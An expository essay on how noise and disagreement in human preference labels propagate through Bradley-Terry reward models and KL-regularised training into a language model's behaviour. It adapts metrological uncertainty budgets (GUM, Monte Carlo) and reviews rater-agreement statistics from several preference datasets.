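# How Uncertainty in Human Labels Carries Through Reward Models into Trained Policies

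## How do people's judgements become a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, but with only that training it often gives unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer to every question. Developers therefore ask people, called raters, to compare answers. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons so that it gives each answer a numerical score, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

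The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, fitting the reward model, and optimising the policy against it. Commercial developers usually then gather new comparisons, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Since raters make mistakes and differ from one another, two developers who followed the same recipe with different raters would end up with somewhat different policies. An uncertainty analysis of RLHF has to estimate the size of that difference.

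### From a click to a score

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes one comparison from it, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting label contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not how strong the preference was or whether it was based on correctness, length or the note of caution.

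Developers often collect several comparisons at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These pairs are strongly correlated. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one ranking together in training. Because 36 pairs from one ranking provide much less evidence than 36 pairs from 36 people, counting labels can overstate how certain a reward model is.

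The reward model itself is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. To connect this number with the rater's click they need a model of choice, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

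The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's weights so that the observed labels are as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all labelled pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

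If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer and the rater's label agrees, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater clicks the wrong button instead, the loss is 2.13 and training narrows the gap, with a pull about seven times as strong. The two pulls balance when 88% of labels favour the Ramaphosa answer, which is the rate the formula predicts for a gap of 2. The formula therefore allows for occasional odd labels, and their frequency sets the size of the gap. It also assumes that all raters share a single reward function, which is doubtful for most questions people ask a chatbot.

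### What the labels leave undetermined

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged. The labels therefore cannot determine this added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*, along with a second lemma that reward functions differing only by such a constant lead to the same ideal policy. The constant is therefore harmless when training with a single reward model.

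The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores causes problems when several reward models are compared. If one model scores the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11, the two agree entirely about the choice. Yet the standard deviation between their scores for either answer is about 7, which would mislead a reader who took it for uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless for this reason. They add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, uses the same remedy and notes that practitioners often overlook it. Subtracting one overall average, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, sets a common zero but doesn't remove the constants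 that vary by prompt. Comparing score differences within a prompt avoids the problem.

Scores for different prompts are hard to compare even within one reward model. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, two answers' scores can be meaningfully compared only where similar comparisons in the training data connect the answers, and raters seldom compare a poem with a piece of code.

The size of a reward model's scores also depends on how consistent the raters were. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying all rewards by a constant and increasing the randomness in raters' choices by the same factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes this randomness at one standard level by convention, so careless raters produce small score gaps and consistent raters produce large ones, even if both groups rank the answers alike on average. A gap of 2 from one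 reward model and a gap of 1 from another may therefore reflect the same difference in quality.

### From a score to a policy

So far, the rater's click has changed only the reward model. It affects the policy through the scores that the reward model gives to answers no rater saw. At this stage of training InstructGPT, OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy generated an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

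Pushing the score up without restraint goes wrong, because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers its labels covered. (What happens to an error in the score under strong optimisation, known as over-optimisation, is a subject of its own.) Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, usually the model after fine-tuning on examples. They look for the policy π that maximises

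average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the new policy's answers of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β means hard optimisation. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive along with others before them:

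π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy's probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels, so the second lemma holds.

Suppose the two answers about South Africa were the only possible ones and the starting policy gave the Ramaphosa answer with probability 40%. With a reward gap of 2, the solution raises this to 52% if β is 4, to 83% if β is 1 and to 97% if β is 0.5. The same labels and reward model lead to quite different behaviour depending on the β that the developer picks.

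Real training only approximates this solution. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to evaluate, so developers sample answers and adjust the weights in small steps, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The answers sampled depend partly on chance, and they affect the final policy.

Training recipes from 2026 keep this structure but change who or what supplies the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a training run with no new human labels. Its developers took an existing public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and used only the prompts from an older preference dataset, so any error in that reward model's labels passed into a policy whose developers had no contact with the raters. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reward from a large language model that reasons about two answers before scoring and ranking them. The developers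 ran it on every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. Other developers avoid learned rewards where they can. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and gives as the reason that a reward model's noise could dominate the training signal. But no program can check whether a reply is tactful, so developers still rely on raters' judgements for much of what people want from an assistant.

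A reward model can also steer behaviour without further training. In best-of-n, the policy draws n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat this procedure as a policy and illustrate it with a model that has two equally likely answers. The worse answer is returned only if all n draws produce it, so the better one is returned with probability 1 − 1/2^n, or 94% for n = 4. They also proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy, although many earlier papers had taken it to be the exact value. In the two-answer example the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing,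 whereas under the KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the closed-form solution to express each difference in reward in terms of ratios of policy probabilities. They then put those ratios into the Bradley-Terry loss, which let them fit the policy directly to the labels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither an explicit reward model nor reinforcement learning.

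### Uncertainty that data can remove, and variation that it cannot

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible, from epistemic uncertainty, which is reducible. Its example of the first is a coin toss, whose outcome stays uncertain however long someone studies the coin. Its example of the second is a person who speaks no Swahili, who may be just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail but can look it up in a dictionary.

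The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty at first seems easy to apply to preference labels. If 88% of raters' clicks favour one answer, the next click is still random, and no amount of data will make it predictable. But the probability of each choice has a true value, and more labels would give a more precise estimate of it. *RewardUQ* adopts this division. It treats the label as random, the underlying reward as fixed, and any remaining uncertainty about the reward as reducible.

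Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region, where labels are fair coin flips, but the question is about another region, where a hidden fact determines every label. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce the uncertainty, but one example from the second would remove it. Something similar can happen with raters. More labels from the same 40 contractors give a better estimate of their preferences, but if customers want something else, only labels from other people will reveal it. OpenAI's researchers worried about this, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they hired a second group of raters, who produced no training data, to see how well the model suited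 people outside the first group.

Variation between raters usually counts as irreducible uncertainty, but *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) observes that part of it may come from the raters' guidelines, which a developer can rewrite. So it makes sense to call an uncertainty reducible only if one also states what one is prepared to collect or change.

### Where chance enters

Anyone who repeated the whole process from the beginning would get a different result, for reasons that arise at six places.

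1. The choice of prompts. A different sample of customers would have asked other questions, and the reward model would have learned from other pairs of answers.
2. The choice of raters. People differ lastingly in what they prefer and in how they use a rating scale. This is disagreement in the strict sense, and another group of 40 would have brought another mixture of tastes.
3. Each rater's inconsistency. The same person may judge the same pair differently on another day, or click on the wrong answer. This part of a label is label noise.
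4. The reward-model seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues separated two layers of it by pretraining five language models that differed only in their seed and fine-tuning each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.
5. The policy-training seed, which also governs the answers that the policy happens to sample during training.
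6. Evaluation. Someone has to pick test prompts, draw answers from the finished policy and have them judged. Even the order of two answers can sway a judge, so Eisenstein and colleagues had a language model judge each pair in both orders, with eight samples for each.

An uncertainty budget, a method from measurement science, would estimate how much each of these sources adds to the total uncertainty. The contributions may differ in size, and they are not independent, because a second round of training starts from a policy that chance variation in the first round has already shaped.

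The raters at the second and third places may now be language models, which produce comparisons far more cheaply than people do. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the human probability of preferring an answer with a model's probability, and ask how closely the two match. A model judge can be made very consistent, which reduces label noise. But if it favours long answers, that bias affects every label, and collecting more labels from the same judge will not average it out.

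## What is an uncertainty budget, and what would it contain here?

An uncertainty budget is a table that lists every source of uncertainty in a result, with its size, its effect on the result and its share of the total. Metrologists, who study measurement, draw up such tables for lengths, masses and voltages. In the late 1970s the International Bureau of Weights and Measures surveyed 32 national laboratories. Nearly all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on what it should be. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), published by JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organisations, sets out the procedure that grew out of this survey. The document is better known by its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, or GUM. In *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty*, Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues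 (2024) count more than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories that must comply with it.

JCGM wanted uncertainties calculated with the GUM to be transferable, meaning that the uncertainty of one result can be used directly to calculate the uncertainty of the next. This makes the GUM attractive for RLHF, where labels are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train a policy.

### Four steps and a voltmeter

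An analyst first states the measurand, the quantity to be measured, and then writes a measurement model, y = f(x₁, …, x_N), which gives the result y in terms of its inputs. The analyst assigns each input a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, and combines these into a standard uncertainty for y.

A Type A evaluation of an input uses the statistics of repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or expert judgement. The types differ in how someone arrived at the number, but both enter the calculation in the same way.

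JCGM gives the example of a voltage that someone reads many times on a digital voltmeter, with a mean of 0.928571 V. The scatter of the readings gives this mean a standard uncertainty of 12 µV (millionths of a volt), a Type A evaluation. The meter may also be slightly out of calibration, which repeated readings would never reveal. Its manufacturer's specification allows an error of up to 15 µV either way. If every value within those limits is equally likely, the standard deviation is 15/√3, or 8.7 µV, a Type B evaluation. Independent uncertainties add as squares, so the total is √(12² + 8.7²), or 14.8 µV. The budget looks like this:

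| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the readings | Type A | 12 µV | 1 | 66% |
| Calibration of the meter | Type B | 8.7 µV | 1 | 34% |
| Total | | 14.8 µV | | 100% |

Such a table helps people decide where to spend effort. Taking four times as many readings would halve the first entry and bring the total down to 10.5 µV. But getting the total below 8.7 µV would take a better meter, however many readings were taken. A developer who buys more labels from the same raters faces a similar limit.

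The sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the amount by which y moves when xᵢ moves by one unit. Both coefficients are 1 here because the result is a simple sum, but often they differ. The power that a resistor turns into heat is V²/R, so an error of 1% in the voltage V changes the power by 2%, while an error of 1% in the resistance R changes it by only 1%. If each has a standard uncertainty of 1%, the power has one of 2.2%, and the voltage accounts for 80% of the variance. The general rule is the law of propagation of uncertainty:

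u(y)² = Σ cᵢ² u(xᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of inputs and r is the correlation between the two. The law follows from treating f as a straight line near the measured values. Small errors δ₁, δ₂ and so on then shift y by c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂ + …. Squaring this sum and averaging it gives the first group of terms from the squares and the second from the cross products, which average to zero when the errors are unrelated.

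The law of propagation of uncertainty can be applied to RLHF only because it does not require a written formula for f. JCGM accepts a model that exists only as an algorithm, and lets analysts measure a sensitivity coefficient by changing one input while holding the others constant.

### Errors that inputs share

Correlations between errors can change the total uncertainty considerably. In another of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000 Ω resistors against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 Ω, and then connects the ten in series. If their errors were independent, the 10,000 Ω chain would have an uncertainty of √10 × 0.1, or 0.32 Ω. But any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the correct uncertainty is 10 × 0.1, or 1 Ω.

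Labels from one rater can share an error, just as resistors calibrated against the same standard can. If a rater is unusually tolerant of refusals, that tolerance biases all of the rater's labels in the same direction.

Shared errors can also cancel. If the laboratory subtracted one resistor's value from another's instead of adding them, the standard's error would cancel because the two coefficients would be +1 and −1. For the same reason, a comparison between two policies trained on the same labels may be more certain than a statement about either policy alone.

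JCGM deals with correlated inputs by giving their common cause its own row in the budget. If a developer asks the same people to label the training data and later judge the finished policy, their tastes affect both training and evaluation. The developer can account for this with a single row for the choice of raters, traced through both stages, without having to estimate a correlation.

### When a straight line is not good enough

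The law of propagation can fail badly if f curves within the range of likely errors. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, published by OIML, 2008), a supplement to the GUM, describes a case from the calibration of microwave power meters in which the result is the sum of two squares, X₁² + X₂². Suppose the best estimates of X₁ and X₂ are both zero, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The slope of a square is zero at zero, so both sensitivity coefficients are zero, and the law gives a result of exactly zero with no uncertainty. But any error in X₁ or X₂ makes the sum positive, and its correct mean and standard deviation are both 0.00005.

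The alternative is a Monte Carlo calculation. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each input, draws one value from each, evaluates f, and repeats this many times. The mean of the results is the estimate, and their standard deviation is its standard uncertainty. The sorted results give an interval that contains a chosen share of them, such as 95%. OIML's supplement recommends this method where a straight line approximates f poorly or the result has a markedly lopsided distribution. The method also suits cases where the derivatives are hard to obtain or the estimate is about as large as its own uncertainty.

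A trained policy meets several of these conditions. In the example of the two answers about South Africa's president, with β at 0.5, a reward gap of 2 raised the probability of the better answer from 40% to 97%. A gap of 1 would have raised it to 83%, and a gap of 3 to 99.6%. An uncertainty of 1 in the gap therefore produces a range that extends much further below 97% than above it, and a straight-line approximation would allow probabilities above 100%. Refusal rates close to zero present the same problem.

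Monte Carlo calculations need many evaluations of f. One example in the supplement, the calibration of a gauge block (a metal block of precisely known length), took 1.26 million trials. That many trials is practical when f is a short formula, but here each evaluation means fitting a reward model and training a policy. Developers can perhaps do only a handful of such runs for a large model, so they need either small models or methods that repeat only part of the process.

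OIML's supplement also advises treating the budget only as a "qualitative tool" when a Monte Carlo calculation is the better method. When f is curved, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so the shares need not add up to the total uncertainty. A budget for a policy can still rank the sources of uncertainty, but its percentages will be rough.

### Which refusal rate?

Suppose the behaviour of interest is how often an assistant refuses to answer. "The policy's refusal rate" sounds like a clear measurand, but it could mean several things, each of which needs a different budget:

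- *The rate of one finished policy.* Its weights are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from testing it. How the raters disagreed no longer matters.
- *The average rate over all the policies that the same recipe could have produced* with other raters, labels and seeds. One training run is then a single draw from a distribution, and every source of chance in the process contributes.
- *The rate of a policy that perfectly followed the preferences of some stated population.* The budget must then also cover ways in which the recipe as a whole misses its target.

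When we trace label uncertainty through to behaviour, we are interested in the average behaviour over repetitions of the recipe. This fits the GUM well enough. JCGM requires a measurand to have an essentially unique value, but when a phenomenon can only be described by a distribution, it allows quantities that characterise the distribution, such as its mean, as measurands.

Even a carefully chosen measurand is not completely defined. JCGM gives the example of measuring the thickness of a sheet of material with a micrometer. The thickness would be slightly different at another place on the sheet, and both values would be right, because the definition did not say where to measure. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. The total uncertainty cannot be smaller than this, and only a fuller definition can reduce it. The detail needed depends on the accuracy required. For example, the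 definition of a steel bar's length must state the temperature if the length is needed to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough.

A refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts, the language, the developer's standing instructions to the model and how randomly the model picks its words. It also depends on what counts as a refusal, since an assistant may answer half of a question, or decline and then offer something safer. If counting such replies as refusals raises the rate from 8% to 12%, testing more prompts will not show which figure is correct.

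JCGM also expects people to correct for known systematic effects before they evaluate the uncertainty, and warns against quoting a larger uncertainty instead. A correction is never perfect, so its own uncertainty goes into the budget. Eisenstein and colleagues made one such correction by judging each pair of answers in both orders.

Whether a bias needs correcting depends on the measurand, the quantity being measured. Suppose a reward model scores refusals higher because its training labels came from unusually cautious raters. If the measurand is the average score over repetitions with fresh raters, the raters' caution is a random effect that the budget should cover. If every repetition uses the same raters, their caution is part of the procedure and not an error. If the measurand is what the assistant's users want, the raters' caution is a systematic effect, and the developer should correct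 the scores before training a policy on them.

### The rows of the budget

A budget for the average refusal rate of a recipe would need at least these rows:

| Source | How to evaluate it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a refusal and of the test conditions | Count refusals under several reasonable definitions | A |
| Training prompts | Draw other prompts from the same users, relabel, refit and retrain | A |
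| Choice of raters | Replace raters together with all their labels, refit and retrain | A |
| Raters' inconsistency | Have the same raters judge the same pairs again | A |
| Reward-model seed | Refit on the same labels with other seeds | A |
| Policy-training seed | Retrain on the same reward model with other seeds | A |
| Test prompts and sampled answers | Use the scatter between prompts and between answers | A |
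| Judge who identifies refusals | Check a sample of decisions against careful readings | A or B |
| Corrections for known biases | Estimate how far each correction may be wrong | A or B |

A finished budget would also give the size of each uncertainty, its sensitivity coefficient and its share of the total. If the measurand refers to people's actual preferences, the budget would also need a row for the form of the reward model, since the Bradley-Terry formula may not describe how people choose. Estimating the size of that uncertainty would largely be a Type B judgement. The KL coefficient β affects how strongly errors in the reward reach the policy, but it has no row because the developer sets it exactly. It belongs in the description of the training recipe.

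Some of these inputs, such as the seed and the group of raters, are categories rather than quantities, so they have no sensitivity coefficient in the usual sense. But the law of propagation uses only the product of a coefficient and an uncertainty. An analyst can estimate this product directly by varying only the seed or only the raters and calculating the standard deviation of the refusal rate.

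Two policies trained on labels from different raters will also differ because of their random seeds, unless the developer keeps the seeds fixed. JCGM warns against counting the same component twice and suggests nested experiments for separating sources. Eisenstein and colleagues used a nested design when they fine-tuned each of five pretrained models five times. Suppose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points when both raters and seeds change, and 2 points when only seeds change. If the two effects are independent, the raters contribute a standard deviation of √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 points.

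Standard deviations estimated from a few runs are also imprecise. By JCGM's approximation, a standard deviation from n observations has a relative uncertainty of 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 10% for 50 observations, 24% for 10 and about 35% for five. A developer who retrains a policy five times will learn roughly how large a contribution is, but could not tell 2 points from 2.5.

### How far the analogy holds

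The GUM was developed around instruments whose physics people understand. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) argue that a trained neural network can serve as the measurement model, but that it generally has no straightforward physical interpretation. They work at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national metrology institute, and one of their examples is a thermometer that checks its own calibration. It contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point, and a learned model with a few interpretable parameters detects when the metal melts. Human preferences provide no comparable fixed point for recalibrating a reward model.

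Metrologists have a method for models fitted to data. GUM-6 (JCGM, 2020), the part of the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* on developing and using measurement models, treats the fitted parameters as uncertain inputs with correlations between them. This works for a calibration curve with two or three parameters, but for a reward model with eight billion weights, a full table of correlations would have more than 10¹⁹ entries. It is more practical to treat the whole training recipe as f, with the prompts, raters, labels and seeds as its inputs. The developer then knows f exactly, since it is a computer program, and the remaining obstacle is the computation needed to run it.

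Labels cause another difficulty because they are categories. A label such as "answer A is better" has no mean or standard deviation, as a voltage measurement would. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GUM does not cover such results. It proposes giving each possible category a probability. Together, these probabilities serve the same purpose as the probability distribution of a measured quantity. A later model can take them as input, so the uncertainty carries forward.

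Preference labels fit this scheme fairly easily. The probability that a rater prefers answer A is a quantity, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts it into a difference between two scores. In the classification of scales that Bilson and colleagues use, scores for answers to one prompt form an interval scale. Differences on such a scale are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, as with calendar years. The refusal rate at the end of the process is an ordinary quantity again, although deciding whether any one answer is a refusal is a classification.

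Bilson and colleagues also list five sources of uncertainty in a classifier: errors in its training data, including wrong labels; inputs that do not determine the category; the choice of model; its fitted parameters; and errors in the new data to which it is applied. All five have counterparts in a reward model. How well they can be separated depends on the type of model. In a case study on land cover in satellite images, a fairly simple statistical classifier represents four of the five explicitly. A second study, on detecting an irregular heartbeat, uses a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the prediction changes. This captures uncertainty from both the data and the model but does not represent the sources individually. Reward models are also large neural networks, so a similar method would give a total uncertainty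 but not the separate entries of a budget. The framework also deals with a classifier's predictions, whereas RLHF then trains a second model to score well on the reward model's predictions.

An uncertainty budget can handle lasting disagreement between raters if the quantity being measured is the share of the population that holds each preference. Suppose half of a population wants an assistant to refuse questions about large doses of a medicine, and the other half wants a full answer. With 10,000 independent labels, a reward model that fits this split gives the two replies nearly equal scores, with a standard uncertainty of only 0.02 in the gap. This estimate is precise, but it represents the population as indifferent when everyone in it has a preference. The share that prefers a refusal has a unique value of 50%, so the GUM can be applied to it. Measurement cannot settle whose preferences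 count or what the assistant should do when they are evenly split, so the developer still has to decide both.

The most serious difference is that training optimises the policy against the measurement. Ordinary instruments can also disturb what they measure. A voltmeter draws a little current and so changes the voltage slightly, which JCGM gives as an example of an effect to correct. Policy training is worse because it turns random error into systematic error. It favours answers with high scores, and some scores are high by mistake. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score will have an error of +1.03 on average, or +1.77 if there are 16 answers.

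Repeating the whole recipe may not expose this error. Each new reward model would overrate different answers, and the policy trained on it would favour those answers, so the runs could have similar refusal rates and all miss what people wanted. JCGM cautions that a small evaluated uncertainty does not guarantee a small error, because someone may have overlooked a systematic effect. To find this error, a developer has to collect new human judgments of the trained policy's answers.

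## How much do raters disagree, and in what ways?

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in one well-known dataset and 24% in another. These figures can't go directly into an uncertainty budget because they combine careless mistakes with lasting differences in taste, which need different remedies.

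Suppose several people score the same answer from 0 to 100. Each score is roughly a sum of four parts:

score = average opinion + rater's habit of scoring high or low + rater's own taste in this answer + momentary error.

If n raters each judge the answer k times, the mean of their scores has the variance

(σ²(habit) + σ²(taste))/n + σ²(error)/(nk).

Recruiting more people raises n, which shrinks every term, while asking the same people again raises k, which shrinks only the last. An error that everyone makes shifts the average opinion itself, so adding raters doesn't correct it. Items with more than one reasonable reading add another kind of variation.

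| Source of variation | More labels from the same raters | More raters |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's inconsistency | Shrinks it | Shrinks it |
| Use of the scale | Allows a correction for each rater | Shrinks it |
| Differences in values | No effect | Average becomes more certain, differences remain |
| Ambiguous items | No effect on the ambiguity | Split becomes more certain, ambiguity remains |
| Errors shared by all raters | No effect | No effect |

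*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how well second-language replies suit a social situation, gives real values for some of these terms. The variance was 0.871 between replies, 0.145 between raters (some were more lenient than others) and 0.391 for everything else. Leniency raises the scores of all replies equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Leaving it out, the reliability was 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69, for one rater's scores and 0.87 for the mean of three raters' scores. The 0.391 combines differences in taste with momentary error, and separating them would require the same rater to judge the same replies more than once.

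### What an agreement rate measures

The most direct way to measure a rater's inconsistency is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the same pairs again in total, and they chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and probably more because the comparisons came from only ten people.

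An agreement rate of 68% can result from an error rate of 20%, rather than 32%. Suppose each person has a settled preference and clicks against it with probability e, independently each time. Two clicks agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e², or 68% when e is 20%.

The same formula holds for two people who share a preference. Two people with opposite preferences who never make a mistake will never agree. If both people mistake a longer answer for a better one, they agree perfectly and are both wrong. Two people who ignore the answers and click on the left one 80% of the time will agree on 68% of pairs. Statisticians therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Kappa would be zero for the two people who ignore the answers.

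Raters can also disagree because one calls a tie and the other doesn't. When two people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, only one of them called a tie.

### Agreement in preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been public only in combined form.

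| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose an answer or a tie, and say whether the preference is slight or significant | Score each answer separately from 1 to 5 |
| Cohen's kappa, weighted by size of disagreement | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Sharply contested pairs | 11% | 15% |

A pair is contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. It is sharply contested if each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. MultiPref has more contested pairs but fewer sharply contested ones, so which dataset looks more divided depends on the definition. Adding raters also makes disagreement more likely. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer 90% of the time, two raters will disagree on 18% of pairs, and four raters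 will have some disagreement on 34%.

Other datasets are harder to assess. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and that they did not filter workers by agreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset are noise. Its estimates for other datasets range from 1.4% to 48%, and labels with 48% noise would be almost worthless, since labels chosen at random would be wrong half the time. But calling a label noise means assuming what the correct label was, so a minority preference can easily look like a mistake.

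### Raters who contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this also happens in RLHF. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response: non-attitudes, which have no opinion behind them; constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind; and measurement artefacts, which come from misreading the task.

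They propose four diagnostics to tell these apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the presentation order, and comparing a rater's responses to different items about the same value. None of these would detect a difference in how raters understand "helpful" if each rater is consistent, for example if one always takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repetition test to the PRISM conversations. They searched for nearly identical exchanges that one person had scored more than once, and found that 136 of 683 pairs of scores, or 20%, differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In their appendix, they report 55% for a pool of 43,933 pairs, but that pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have good reason to score differently.

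In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to labels in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. They also based the classifications partly on content, reasoning that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting.

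Their second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words. On these, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart was 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0, and 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

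The paper's appendix supports smaller effects than its best-known result, which is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme. They divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected for random prompts scored by the same person, then split the raters at the median of this ratio. The more consistent half gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

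To get majority verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Filtering out the less steady half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, compared with drawing from all raters. Drawing only from the less steady half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% appears to add both changes together. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so fewer verdicts would flip on ordinary ones.

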